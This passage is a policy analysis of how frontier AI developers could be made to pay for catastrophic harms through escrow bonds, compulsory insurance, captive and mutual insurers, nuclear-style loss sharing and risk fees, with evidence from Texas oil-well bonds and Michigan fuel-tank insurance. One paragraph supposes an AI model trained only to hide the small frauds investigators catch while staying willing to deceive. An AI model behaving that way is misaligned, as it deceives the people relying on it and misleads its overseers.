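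Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, before a planned public sale of shares. In it, the company warns that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes the company's statement that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

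Companies have legal reasons to include such warnings, but Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover one large claim in full, a $1.5bn copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses). After a disaster, those parties might claim against the same cash as the victims.

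Anthropic and OpenAI have considered using investors' money to pay claims against them, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* describes OpenAI's idea as a form of self-insurance that would draw on the roughly $60bn it had raised. CSIS says both companies also reportedly explored captive insurers, which they would own. Developers therefore already expect to bear large claims themselves, but without a binding rule they could still spend money earmarked for claims on chips.

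OpenAI would find it harder than Anthropic to provide a large sum. Its revenue reached $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, but *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of more than $10.9bn. OpenAI therefore depends on investors, who still seem willing to fund it. It is raising money at a valuation of $1.25tn, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026). If it sold $10bn of new shares at that valuation to fund an escrow account, its existing owners would give up less than 1% of the company. For $100bn, they would give up about 7%.

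Those terms are available only before a disaster. Trout points out that investors facing a sudden $20bn liability might put in more money, or might rush to sell and push OpenAI into bankruptcy.

In mid-2025, Trout thought a $20bn bill was very unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet or Meta, which each had annual revenue in the hundreds of billions and a market value above $1tn. xAI was much smaller, with a valuation of $80bn and annualised revenue of about $100m. Trout thought it less exposed than other start-ups because of its computing equipment and the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest person, but victims normally couldn't make Musk pay. xAI has since become part of Musk's SpaceX, which earns $15bn a year from its contract with Anthropic. A disaster that stopped Anthropic from operating could therefore also weaken SpaceX, which would matter if the two had promised to share each other's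 losses.

### The cost of locking money away

We again assume that holding money in escrow costs a developer 8% of the sum each year. The table compares this cost with each developer's annualized revenue (third-quarter revenue times four), which is $67bn for Anthropic and $40bn for OpenAI.

Neither company's total spending on computing is certain, but we can put an upper limit on each. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's revenue now exceeds its computing costs, so in the second quarter those costs were running at less than about $46bn a year. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss imply total operating costs of about $84bn a year, and computing is only part of that. The true shares of computing costs at those dates were therefore higher than the minimums in the table. The last column shows a hypothetical company with $200bn of revenue, closer in scale to Alphabet and Meta.

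| Sum in escrow | Yearly cost at 8% | Share of Anthropic's revenue | Share of Anthropic's computing costs | Share of OpenAI's revenue | Share of OpenAI's computing costs | Share of $200bn revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $0.08bn | 0.12% | More than 0.17% | 0.2% | More than 0.09% | 0.04% |
| $10bn | $0.8bn | 1.2% | More than 1.7% | 2% | More than 0.9% | 0.4% |
| $100bn | $8bn | 12% | More than 17% | 20% | More than 9% | 4% |

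The cost is mostly forgone profit, so the $8bn a year for holding $100bn wouldn't appear as an expense in the accounts unless the developer had borrowed the money. But it is more than Anthropic's adjusted operating profit, which was about $7.4bn a year at the third quarter's 11% margin. At the higher rate used earlier, 11% instead of 8%, every figure in the table would be more than a third higher.

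Escrow may cost a developer about as much as insurance. If insurers would sell $10bn of cover at 6–10% of the limit, the premium would be $0.6bn–$1bn a year, compared with $0.8bn for escrow. The insurer would also bear the loss, which is worth about $0.1bn a year to the developer if a full payout has a 1% chance each year. A developer with plenty of cash might reasonably choose either. Insurance would be far easier for a developer without the cash, but insurers don't offer $10bn of cover.

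A $10bn requirement therefore looks affordable for all the leading developers, but it is less clear whether it would change their behaviour. Trout doubts that the chief executives of OpenAI and xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash at all times. These executives believe they are in a race that could decide the future of humanity, and a charge of 1% or 2% of revenue is small by comparison.

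That is a good reason not to expect a bond to slow the race, but a weaker objection to using one to encourage particular precautions. In the earlier example, halving the risk saved enough in holding costs to pay for the precaution. A finance department may care about that saving even if the chief executive would never delay a model for it. However, a fixed sum like the one in Trout's example would not offer this saving.

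### How large the harms could be

A $500m policy would cover half of the $1bn property loss that the FRONTIER Act and New York's RAISE Act set as the threshold for catastrophe. At the high end, Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16tn, a useful reference point for an AI-assisted pandemic.

| Source of money, or size of harm | Amount |
|---|---|
| **Outside capital** | |
| Specialist AI policy, per customer | $25m–$50m |
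| First catastrophe bonds from five developers, in total | $350m–$500m |
| Catastrophe insurance that one developer could probably buy | Up to about $500m |
| AI catastrophe bond market after several years of growth | $3bn–$5bn |
| Most insurance that any company assembles | About $20bn |
| **Developers' own resources** | |
| Anthropic's cash, October 2026 | $131bn |
| New shares OpenAI could sell for about 7% of the company | $100bn, if investors would buy them |
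| Alphabet's and Meta's net assets, mid-2025 | Hundreds of billions each |
| **Harms** | |
| Statutory threshold for property damage | $1bn |
| Disaster in the running illustration | $100bn |
| COVID-19's cost to the United States | $16tn |

The $16tn is about 120 times Anthropic's cash and more than 14 times the surplus of all US property and casualty insurers. That figure measures harm to society, and courts would probably award much less, since many people who lost income or schooling in a pandemic would have no legal claim. Even if valid claims came to only 5% of the $16tn, they would total $800bn.

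The feasible sums therefore suit a middle range of disasters, those costing from about $1bn to perhaps $100bn. Within that range, the developer's own money would pay for most of the compensation. An outside insurer with $500m at risk would be more useful for inspecting the developer and pricing the risk than for the money it paid out. A regulator could require both, with the developer's escrow covering most of the sum and the insurer bearing part of every loss so that it had a reason to examine the developer.

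### Smaller firms, open weights and foreign developers

A fixed requirement that would be a small expense for Anthropic could put a smaller developer out of business. A $1bn escrow account would cost $80m a year, which is 16% of revenue for a company just above the RAISE Act's $500m revenue threshold. It would be 1.6% for a company with $5bn of revenue, the level that helps define the FRONTIER Act's largest developers. Cohere had about $100m of annualised revenue in May 2025, so the account would have cost it 80% of revenue.

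Trout suggests that if an insurance mandate covered smaller developers, those doing less business could carry less insurance. That would keep them solvent, but it would weaken the link between the requirement and the risk, because a small company with few customers can still train a dangerous model. A requirement based on risk would be fairer to a small company whose model is safer, since a developer with a tenth of the risk would post a tenth as much in the *a* = 1 illustration. But the company would first have to pay for an assessment good enough to prove that its model is safer, and a thorough set of tests costs about as much for a small company as for a large one.

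Captive insurers could give large developers another advantage, since smaller ones would still have to buy cover from a market that offers little of it. Banning captives would put all developers in the same position, but might leave none of them able to comply. A jointly owned insurer, as Trout proposes, could fill the gap, but it would almost certainly be a monopoly. If the largest developers controlled it, they would influence how much new competitors pay to join.

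Having fewer developers could reduce risk or increase it. Each company might feel less pressure to skip tests, but more of the economy would depend on each remaining model. A single defect could then cause more damage at once, which is the kind of loss insurers least want to cover.

A risk-scaled requirement would be especially expensive for developers that release a model's weights. They can't withdraw the model later, so a regulator would have reason to hold their money for many years. Keeping $10bn posted for ten years would cost a developer $8bn, while anyone could run the model without paying the developer. A company with other sources of income, such as Meta, might accept this, but a start-up almost certainly could not.

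The requirement is partly meant to make open release more expensive if it is more dangerous. But the developer would pay for the possible harm while researchers and other companies received most of the benefit for free, so it might withhold a model even when the total benefit exceeded the expected harm. A public grant towards the cost of holding the funds could correct this for models that seemed worth releasing, though officials would then have to estimate the benefits as well as the risks.

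The requirement is hard to enforce against foreign developers. According to CSIS, in 2012 the United States and its allies cut off marine liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports required that insurance, so most shipowners stopped carrying the oil and Iran's exports fell sharply. A country could likewise refuse to let companies sell access to an AI model unless its developer had posted funds there. Those funds could help victims of a foreign developer even more than victims of a domestic one, because local courts might be unable to reach the foreign developer's other assets.

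The comparison with ports does not hold for open-weight models, because people can download them without passing through a similar checkpoint. A foreign developer that sold nothing in the country could ignore the rule, and domestic developers would complain that only they had to pay. The charge could be modest, since a developer would have to raise its prices by 1–2% to pass on the full cost of a $10bn requirement. At $100bn, Anthropic would have to raise prices by 12% and OpenAI by 20%, and customers might well leave.

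Governments might also help their own developers comply. In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that list AI as a priority for specialised insurance and call for reserves to support such cover. CSIS presents this as a policy to speed up AI adoption. If a foreign state backed a developer's insurer, victims might be better protected, but neither the developer nor a private investor would have much at risk. A regulator would have to decide whether to count this backing towards the required amount.

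### If a developer can't afford the cover

Supporters answer most of these objections by arguing that a company that can't afford to cover the harm it might cause shouldn't impose that risk on other people. They are right about the developer in the original illustration. Without the precaution, its model was profitable only because other people bore most of the expected loss. A requirement that forced it to withdraw the model would have worked as intended, unless users valued the model at well above what they paid.

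The reply is less convincing when the developer has to provide the whole sum in advance. Suppose a much safer model has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $100bn of harm. The expected harm is $10m a year, which even a fairly small company could pay, but holding $100bn in escrow would cost $8bn a year. The rule would close a developer that couldn't afford this, even though its business might be worthwhile.

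Insurance normally solves this by charging many customers a little instead of requiring each to hold the full sum, but there is too little cover available for that to work here. An insurer might refuse cover because a model is too dangerous, or only because the insurer has no data or already has too many customers using the same model. Trout accepts that developers should pay high premiums, but thinks it would be self-defeating to try to make AI development safe by halting it just because nobody would sell the cover.

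For the very largest disasters, the reply would rule out more than most of its supporters intend. No developer could afford cover for $16tn, so all of them would have to stop building any model with a realistic chance of causing such a loss. Legislators who want that result should prohibit those models explicitly, because a $10bn bond would let a developer release one after providing less than a thousandth of the money its victims might need.

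## Do bonds and compulsory insurance make firms safer?

A funding requirement could be worth having if it led developers to cause less harm, even if they never became honest about their risk. Nobody has tested this on AI developers. But economists have measured pollution before and after Texas made thousands of oil and gas producers post bonds, and before and after Michigan moved its petrol stations from a flat-fee state fund to private insurance.

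### Bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

An old oil or gas well can contaminate groundwater unless its owner plugs it, but the owner has to pay for this after the well has stopped earning money. An owner with few assets may walk away, leaving an "orphan" well to the state. The Texas House Committee on Environmental Regulation's *Interim Report 2002* (2002) describes how producers passed declining wells to operators with lower and lower costs, until some belonged to companies that couldn't afford to plug them. A few operators bought inactive wells, sold the equipment and went out of business. Until 2001 an operator with a clean four-year record could pay a $100 fee instead of posting a bond.

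A law passed that year largely ended this option. Operators had to provide a bond, letter of credit or cash worth $2 for each foot of well depth, or a blanket sum of $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 100 and $250,000 for more than 100. A $25,000 bond would cost $3,000 a year at 12% of its face value, which the regulator considered a reasonable price. Even that was a lot for the smallest fifth of operators, whose revenue was below about $27,000 a year.

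Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied the rule's effects. Each operator became subject to the rule when it renewed its annual licence, in a month the state had assigned. For a year from March 2002, some operators therefore had to hold bonds while similar ones didn't yet, so Boomhower could compare their output in the same month.

The rule raised the share of operators leaving the industry by five or six percentage points that year, from about 10%. Boomhower's *Online Appendix* breaks down the departures by size, for firms that were already producing before 1997:

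| Operators by size | Left in the year before the rule | Left in the year it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

The smallest 80% of operators also cut production by about 5% once they had to post bonds. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records. That year, 12.8% of the smaller operators' most productive leases changed hands, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Some expensive production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped.

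Pollution fell sharply. Departing firms left 65% fewer orphan wells per lease, and violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%. Well blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas) fell by 69%, or by 51% after allowing for the trend in neighbouring Louisiana. The American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019), reports that violations fell among small drillers but not large ones, and that the small drillers with the worst records left the industry.

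The evidence is strongest for departures and orphan wells. Violations and blowouts began falling in June 2001, when the law passed, rather than as each operator's renewal date arrived, so something else in Texas could have contributed. However, Boomhower checked the state's other new oil and gas rules and found them mostly procedural. Operators also had a reason to improve before renewal, because bond sellers looked at their safety records. Boomhower couldn't reliably match blowouts to individual operators, so it is unclear whether small firms caused the drop in blowouts.

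The bonds were far too small for the threat of losing them to explain the whole effect. An operator with 100 wells posted $500 per well, while plugging a well and cleaning up the site cost about $14,300 on average. Most of the effect probably came from operators having to persuade someone else to provide the bond. Some surety companies reportedly demanded cash collateral for the full amount, and producers' groups complained that the rule was driving small firms out of business. Many small firms did leave the industry, but they abandoned fewer wells, whereas the state's comptroller had feared that their exit would lead to more abandoned wells.

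Small bonds still leave taxpayers with a large bill. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars as numbers, depths, and costs rise* (Cowan, 2026) puts the cost of dealing with the state's orphan wells at a record $202m. Across 15 states, the money set aside covers less than 2% of the projected clean-up cost, according to ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death*. Utah has moved towards scaling bonds to risk, using facts a regulator can check. The Environmental Defense Fund's *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026) reports that operators there must post more if they have more low-producing or at-risk wells.

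The Texas results don't transfer easily to frontier AI. Texas had more than 8,000 producers, so the worst could leave and others could take over their wells. If a bond drove out one of five frontier developers, the industry would lose a fifth of its firms, and the one that left might not be the most dangerous. The largest Texas operators, which could already pay for their damage, barely changed their behaviour. A developer with enough cash to pay for a likely disaster might not change much either.

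### Insurance for underground fuel tanks

In the late 1980s, new federal rules required owners of underground fuel tanks to have at least $1m of cover for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to provide it. Owners typically paid about $100 per tank each year, whatever the tank's age or condition, and most of the remaining money came from fuel taxes. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

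Private insurers set premiums according to risk. One major insurer's base premium ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for an old single-walled one, and a previous leak added 10–20% to the premium. For a station with three 25-year-old tanks, replacing them a year sooner saved about $3,300 in premiums, more than the roughly $2,700 cost of doing the work early.

Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003. The yearly rate fell from 6.51 to 2.56 leaks per 100 facilities in Michigan and from 5.23 to 2.82 in Illinois. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's original rate. Over eight years this meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks, which would have cost about $400m to clean up.

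About half of the extra improvement over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout. At these stations, the number of tanks over 20 years old was the same before and after the change in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from stations that eventually closed. The ones that closed in Michigan were more prone to leaks, though the share that closed was no larger than in Illinois.

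Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks than its neighbours, so it had more room to improve as federal technical standards tightened. Owners with private insurance might also have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums. Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the penalty for not reporting a leak was $11,000 a day and buyers normally test a site before buying it. They still wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that later closed their funds.

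All the owners in this study were insured, so it compares two kinds of insurance rather than insurance with none, which makes it useful evidence on moral hazard. Owners kept old tanks longer when their premiums didn't depend on risk. But the risk was easier for these insurers to assess than AI risk is, because steel corrodes predictably and anyone can find out how old a tank is.

### When insurance leads to more care

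According to Trout, such results depend on whether moral hazard outweighs insurers' efforts to counter it through pricing, inspections and conditions. That varies with the kind of customer, risk and insurer, and with how the insurance market works. There is also more room for insurance to improve safety when firms were taking too little care beforehand. Trout expects the most benefit for rare disasters that hurt people who aren't the firm's customers, because they can't punish an unsafe firm by taking their business elsewhere.

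In the running illustration, the $0.3bn precaution saves an uninsured developer $0.1bn a year on its own assets. With full cover of $100bn, the developer no longer gets that saving, but the precaution cuts expected claims by $0.5bn. If the insurer passes on more than 20% of that cut ($0.1bn) as a lower premium, the developer has a stronger reason to take care than it had without insurance. It will buy the precaution only if the insurer passes on more than 60% ($0.3bn). An insurer that can't tell whether the precaution works will pass on little or nothing.

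The $500m of cover that insurers might actually sell would do much less to either weaken or strengthen the developer's incentive to take care. A $100bn disaster would still ruin the developer, so the cover would create little moral hazard for disasters of that size. But the premium would also be too small for a discount to pay for the precaution, so the insurer would have to influence the developer mainly through inspections and policy conditions.

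### Nuclear inspections and cyber insurance

Nuclear power is the most encouraging example of insurers doing this. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how nuclear insurers regularly send specialised engineers to inspect plants and, because they have few past accidents to study, estimate risk from the ways a plant could fail. American Nuclear Insurers, which shares its recommendations with plant operators, is the only pool providing the industry's liability cover, so an operator can't avoid a recommendation it dislikes by switching to a more lenient insurer.

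The operators also own a mutual insurer, which requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. The institute once got a utility's two most senior executives dismissed by taking warnings they had ignored to the company's board and the federal regulator.

It is hard to say how much insurance contributed to this success, because there is no comparable group of uninsured plants and the dismissals depended partly on a regulator with power over the utility. Trout also credits peer pressure and the industry's shared dependence on public trust. American nuclear utilities also mostly served separate regions, so they could share safety lessons without helping a direct competitor.

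Cyber insurance is a less favourable precedent. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use the experience of cybersecurity to argue against relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. A cyber insurer has many customers, so inspecting each one closely would cost too much. Attackers change their methods, so past claims are a poor guide to future ones. An insurer that demands expensive security improvements can also lose business to one that only requires a completed questionnaire.

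Insurance can also make it harder to learn from an attack. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods, 2022) examines how companies use lawyers to keep the findings of breach investigations confidential. This protects a company in court, but people who could prevent later breaches may learn less from the investigation. Trout cites the paper as evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers avoid liability, and thinks no-fault liability would reduce the problem because companies would gain less from hiding mistakes. A developer would still have a reason to hide evidence that its model caused the harm.

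### Which precedent does AI resemble?

Insurers of frontier AI, like insurers of nuclear power, would have few potential customers, each large enough to justify a team of specialist inspectors. But an insurer with only five customers would lose about a fifth of its business by refusing one. That gives each developer bargaining power, unless the law requires cover and no one else sells it.

In other respects AI is closer to cybersecurity. A reactor runs for decades, while a developer may replace its best model within months, so an inspector's findings about a model go out of date quickly. Nuclear insurers could make up for a lack of accident data by studying how plants fail, but analysts have no accepted method of doing this for a general-purpose model. Attackers will also look for ways around whatever safeguards an insurer approves.

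When developers compete, those that move fastest may be the ones that most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. Insurance could correct this, because insurers usually charge more when a risk is uncertain. But insurers that compete on price can suffer from the same curse, which is one reason Trout favours a single specialised insurer, preferably a mutual.

### The developer's own money or someone else's

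A developer that would lose its own money in a disaster has a reason to take even precautions that no outsider can see, whereas insurance rewards only those the insurer notices. But the incentive from a developer's own money depends on how risky the developer believes it is. The table shows how much a precaution that halves a 1% yearly risk is worth to a developer that estimates the risk correctly, and to an overconfident one that puts it at 0.01%. The insurer's estimate is correct in both cases.

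| Arrangement | Yearly saving if the developer believes 1% | Yearly saving if it believes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| $20bn of its own assets, no insurance | $0.1bn | $1m |
| $100bn of its own money at stake | $0.5bn | $5m |
| Full insurance at a flat premium | $0 | $0 |
| Full insurance, 40% of the reduction in claims passed on | $0.2bn | $0.2bn |
| Full insurance, all of the reduction passed on | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |

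A large bond would therefore do little to make an overconfident developer safer, even if the developer put up all the money itself. An accurately priced insurance policy would persuade it to take more care, because it would have to pay the premium even if it disagreed with the insurer about the risk. This is a strong argument for having outsiders assess the risk, though the table assumes far more cover than any insurer would sell.

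According to Trout, economic models suggest that requiring a firm to hold assets may work better when the firm mainly controls the probability of an accident, and insurance when the firm mainly controls the size of the harm. AI developers control some of both, so economic theory doesn't settle which would work better for them. Testing before release could make a disaster less likely, while monitoring and the ability to shut a model down could limit the damage.

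Catastrophe bond investors, like insurers, are outside the firm, but they are less likely to inspect it. If 200 investors each held $0.5m of a $100m bond, none of them would pay $2m for an investigation that mostly benefited the others. They would need to appoint someone to investigate for them and share the cost.

### Captives and mutuals

Insurance from a captive, an insurer that the developer owns, leaves the developer's incentives almost unchanged. Suppose the developer buys $10bn of cover from its captive for $0.1bn a year. If it takes the precaution and the captive halves the premium, the developer saves $0.05bn a year but the captive earns $0.05bn less, so their owners gain nothing from the discount. If the owners funded the captive from the developer's existing $20bn, the precaution is still worth only $0.1bn a year to them. If they added $10bn of new money, it is worth $0.15bn a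 year, the same as with an escrow account of that size.

Captives would also keep sceptical outsiders from examining the models. A regulator could therefore allow only captives that passed a substantial share of the risk to an independent reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. The reinsurer would then have a reason to inspect the models, provided its potential losses were large enough to justify the work.

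A mutual changes incentives more, because each developer would lose money from the others' mistakes. If five members shared a $10bn loss equally, the one responsible would pay $2bn and the other four would pay $8bn between them. The responsible developer would have less reason to be careful than if it bore the whole loss, but its competitors would have a strong reason to check on it. They would also have a commercial interest in seeing its unreleased models, so the mutual would need inspectors who did not share what they learned with members' research teams.

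### Could insurance replace safety rules?

Sceptics worry that legislators who require insurance will think they have dealt with the problem and won't pass direct safety rules. This is plausible, since the White House already presents lawsuits as an alternative to new regulation. Developers could also aim to satisfy their insurers instead of making their models safer, for example by writing better safety frameworks if insurers gave discounts for having them.

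Trout replies that insurance is meant to support regulation, not replace it. Insurers that expect to pay for disasters have reasons to fund safety research and lobby for stricter rules, and what they learn could help regulators write better ones. Direct rules also have weaknesses. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that small tank owners could escape fines through bankruptcy and that firms ignored requirements to manage their risks. Insurance could lead to efficient precautions where fines and requirements failed.

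Private insurance also reinforced existing regulation of fuel tanks by giving owners a reason to comply early. Owners of old tanks had until December 1998 to meet federal standards for corrosion protection. In Illinois, the number of active stations dropped abruptly in 1999, just after the deadline. Michigan had no such drop, because most of its substandard stations had already closed or upgraded.

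The Michigan evidence addresses the worry about enforcement better than the one about politics. Federal standards were already law when Michigan's tank owners had to buy private insurance, whereas a legislature could require AI insurance before it had any technical safety standards. The tank insurers also rewarded newer tanks with better corrosion protection, which did prevent leaks. An AI insurer would need to find measures with an equally clear link to harm, and to test them itself rather than accept a developer's description.

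## What can be done about losses larger than any bond?

Some losses are too large for any fund to cover. COVID-19 cost the United States about 120 times what Anthropic has in cash, and after a disaster that killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil calls such harms "practically non-compensable". The term also covers a disaster that stops the courts from working, and one that kills a million people and bankrupts the company responsible.

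A capped requirement can still give developers a small incentive to reduce these risks. If a developer's assessment includes the chance of causing a pandemic, reducing that chance lowers the required amount and the yearly cost of holding it. But the developer saves nothing if its assessed risk still calls for more than the cap. With a $10bn cap, a developer whose risk calls for $100bn could halve that risk and still have to post $10bn.

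### Do precautions against smaller losses prevent larger ones?

The cap would matter less if, as Weil argues, the precautions that prevent insurable losses mostly reduce catastrophic risk too. That depends on whether small and large disasters start in the same way.

Precautions against smaller losses sometimes also prevent losses larger than any bond. A criminal gang that stole a model's weights might use them for ransomware, and a hostile state might use them to attack power grids. Better security would stop both, so an insurer worried only about ransomware would still insist on it. Weil gives the example of a July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach revealed weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, problems that could also lead to far worse outcomes.

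The claim fails when the two kinds of disaster need different precautions. Suppose a developer with $20bn of assets and a $2bn insurance policy is considering two measures that each cost $50m a year. Monitoring its agents' payments would cut the yearly chance of a $2bn fraud from 10% to 5%, saving $100m a year in expected claims. Screening for biological misuse would halve the 0.1% yearly chance of a $16tn pandemic. That would reduce expected harm by $8bn a year, but expected claims by only $1m and the developer's own expected losses by $10m. Even if the insurer passed on every saving through lower premiums, the developer would pay for the monitoring but not the screening.

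It also fails for measures that limit how bad a disaster gets, such as a way to shut down every copy of a model within an hour, because the insurer would lose its $2bn either way.

The most worrying precautions remove only the visible symptoms. A developer might train a model to stop committing the small frauds that investigators catch, without changing whatever made it willing to deceive people. Claims would fall, and customers might then trust the model with more important work. Insurance conditions therefore make sense for security and containment, but a regulator would have to require biological screening and emergency shutdown directly.

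### How US nuclear operators share a loss

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in 1957. The Price-Anderson Act makes reactor owners buy insurance, charges all of them after a serious accident at any plant, and limits their total liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* give the current figures.

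| Layer | Who pays | Most it provides per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | Insurers of the site where the accident happens | $500m |
| Charge after the accident | Owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158m per reactor | $15.0bn |
| 5% surcharge | The same owners, about $7.9m per reactor | $0.75bn |
| **Limit on the industry's liability** | | **About $16.3bn** |
| Anything above the limit | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

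The first layer costs a site with one reactor an average premium of about $1.1m a year, or 0.2% of the cover, compared with the 6–10% that Trout expects insurers to charge AI developers. Insurers have never paid out the full first layer. Their largest bill, for the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, was about $71m including legal costs. They advanced living expenses to evacuated families almost immediately, but the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

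The second layer costs the owners nothing until an accident happens, but it works only if they can pay then. To protect the owners, the law limits the charge to $24.7m per reactor each year, or about $2.3bn a year across all reactors. Collecting the full amount would therefore take almost seven years, and victims might have to wait.

Critics call the liability limit an unjustified subsidy, because owners don't pay the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has caused more than $90bn of damage to the public. The limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8bn. Supporters reply that victims are assured of money that they might not get through ordinary lawsuits.

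Trout wants a limit for AI too, and argues that insolvency already limits what any company pays. A legal limit set well above a developer's assets, with compulsory insurance, would put more money at stake than unlimited liability does. That works for the developer in the illustration, which has $20bn. But a limit of $16.3bn would protect about $115bn of Anthropic's cash from victims' claims. Trout suggests that raising the limit far above $200bn would make developers do less rather than take more care, but there is no data yet to support this.

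The nuclear scheme would also need a different way to divide the cost. It charges owners the same amount for every large reactor, so an owner can't reduce its share by running a safer plant.

### Making other developers pay the excess

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to cover the rest, with riskier developers paying more. The proposal is based on state guaranty funds, through which insurers pay the claims owed by a failed insurer.

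Suppose the developer in the illustration causes its $100bn disaster and pays $20bn before going bankrupt. Four other developers owe the remaining $80bn. If their shares of the group's risk are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, they pay $32bn, $24bn, $16bn and $8bn.

This gives them a strong reason to watch one another. The $0.3bn precaution would cut the yearly chance of the disaster by half a percentage point, saving the four a combined $0.4bn a year in expected payments. They would gain even if they paid for the precaution themselves. None would pay for it alone, because the one with the largest share would save only $0.16bn. They would have to agree on how to split the cost and check that the first developer took the precaution. Friedman also expects developers to share safety tools more readily, because a competitor's accident would cost them money.

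The same cooperation could become collusion. Developers that meet to agree on safety standards could also agree to delay products, keep prices high or set standards that a new competitor can't afford to meet. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under American competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. A narrow exemption for testing, security and incident reports would be safer than a broad one, but it might exclude an agreement to slow down, which could be the most valuable kind.

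One developer's failure could also cause the others to fail. A $32bn bill might bankrupt a developer, and the remaining three would then owe more just as investors were selling AI shares. Spreading the payments over several years, as the nuclear scheme does, would reduce this danger, but victims would wait longer for compensation.

Friedman would estimate riskiness from computing power, model size and AI revenue. These are easy to measure, but a formula based on them would reward developers for being small rather than careful. To reward care, the formula would also need to include safeguards, which developers would then have an incentive to exaggerate.

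The Future of Life Institute's model bill, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), shares liability more narrowly. Victims could claim the whole sum from any frontier developer that helped build or release the AI model, such as the maker of a base model that another developer had fine-tuned. If one developer had built and released the model alone, no competitor would owe anything.

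### The expectation of a rescue

Friedman would normally make the developer responsible for a loss use up its own money before others paid, to preserve its incentive to take care. He would consider an exception for a developer that was close to a safety breakthrough, or whose technology might otherwise go to a less scrupulous buyer, though this would give every developer a reason to seem indispensable.

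Governments create the same problem even without a law. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that a government can't credibly promise in advance not to rescue a critical industry or help disaster victims. If the owners in the illustration think there is an even chance that a rescue would preserve their $20bn, the precaution is worth $0.05bn a year to them instead of $0.1bn.

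The government could face enormous pressure to step in. The September 2001 attacks cost about $150bn in today's money, of which deaths and property damage made up $56bn. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the rest to fear. Insurers also stopped covering terrorism, which grounded aircraft and halted construction projects whose loans required insurance. The federal government then agreed to share future terrorism losses with insurers. Trout and colleagues call this programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, whereas the nuclear scheme has earned the government a modest profit.

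One proposal would have the government agree in advance to cover AI losses above what the industry can bear, and ask for safety measures and payments in return. The government could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of models.

A government can help victims without protecting the shareholders who profited from the risk. It could pay the victims, take over their claims against the developer, and let the shareholders lose everything. If the developer's safety research was too valuable to lose, the government could keep the laboratory running under new owners, which would address most of Friedman's concern.

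### A fee when no payout is possible

Trout would go further and charge developers for the risk itself. They would pay a compulsory fee on each large training run and get government cover in return. Officials would take the probability of each disaster from the survey of experts and estimate the harm it would do.

If a model had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $16tn disaster, the fee would be $1.6bn. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity is expected to cause other people. Halving the risk would save the developer $0.8bn. This incentive would work however little the developer owned, because the fee would be due before the model was trained. The fee could therefore discourage developers from risking even extinction, after which the government's promise to pay would be worthless.

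The fee works as a tax on risk only if it reflects the developer's precautions. Trout recommends a formula based on computing power, which would not reflect them. If the government's cover also protected the developer's own assets, the scheme could make developers less careful.

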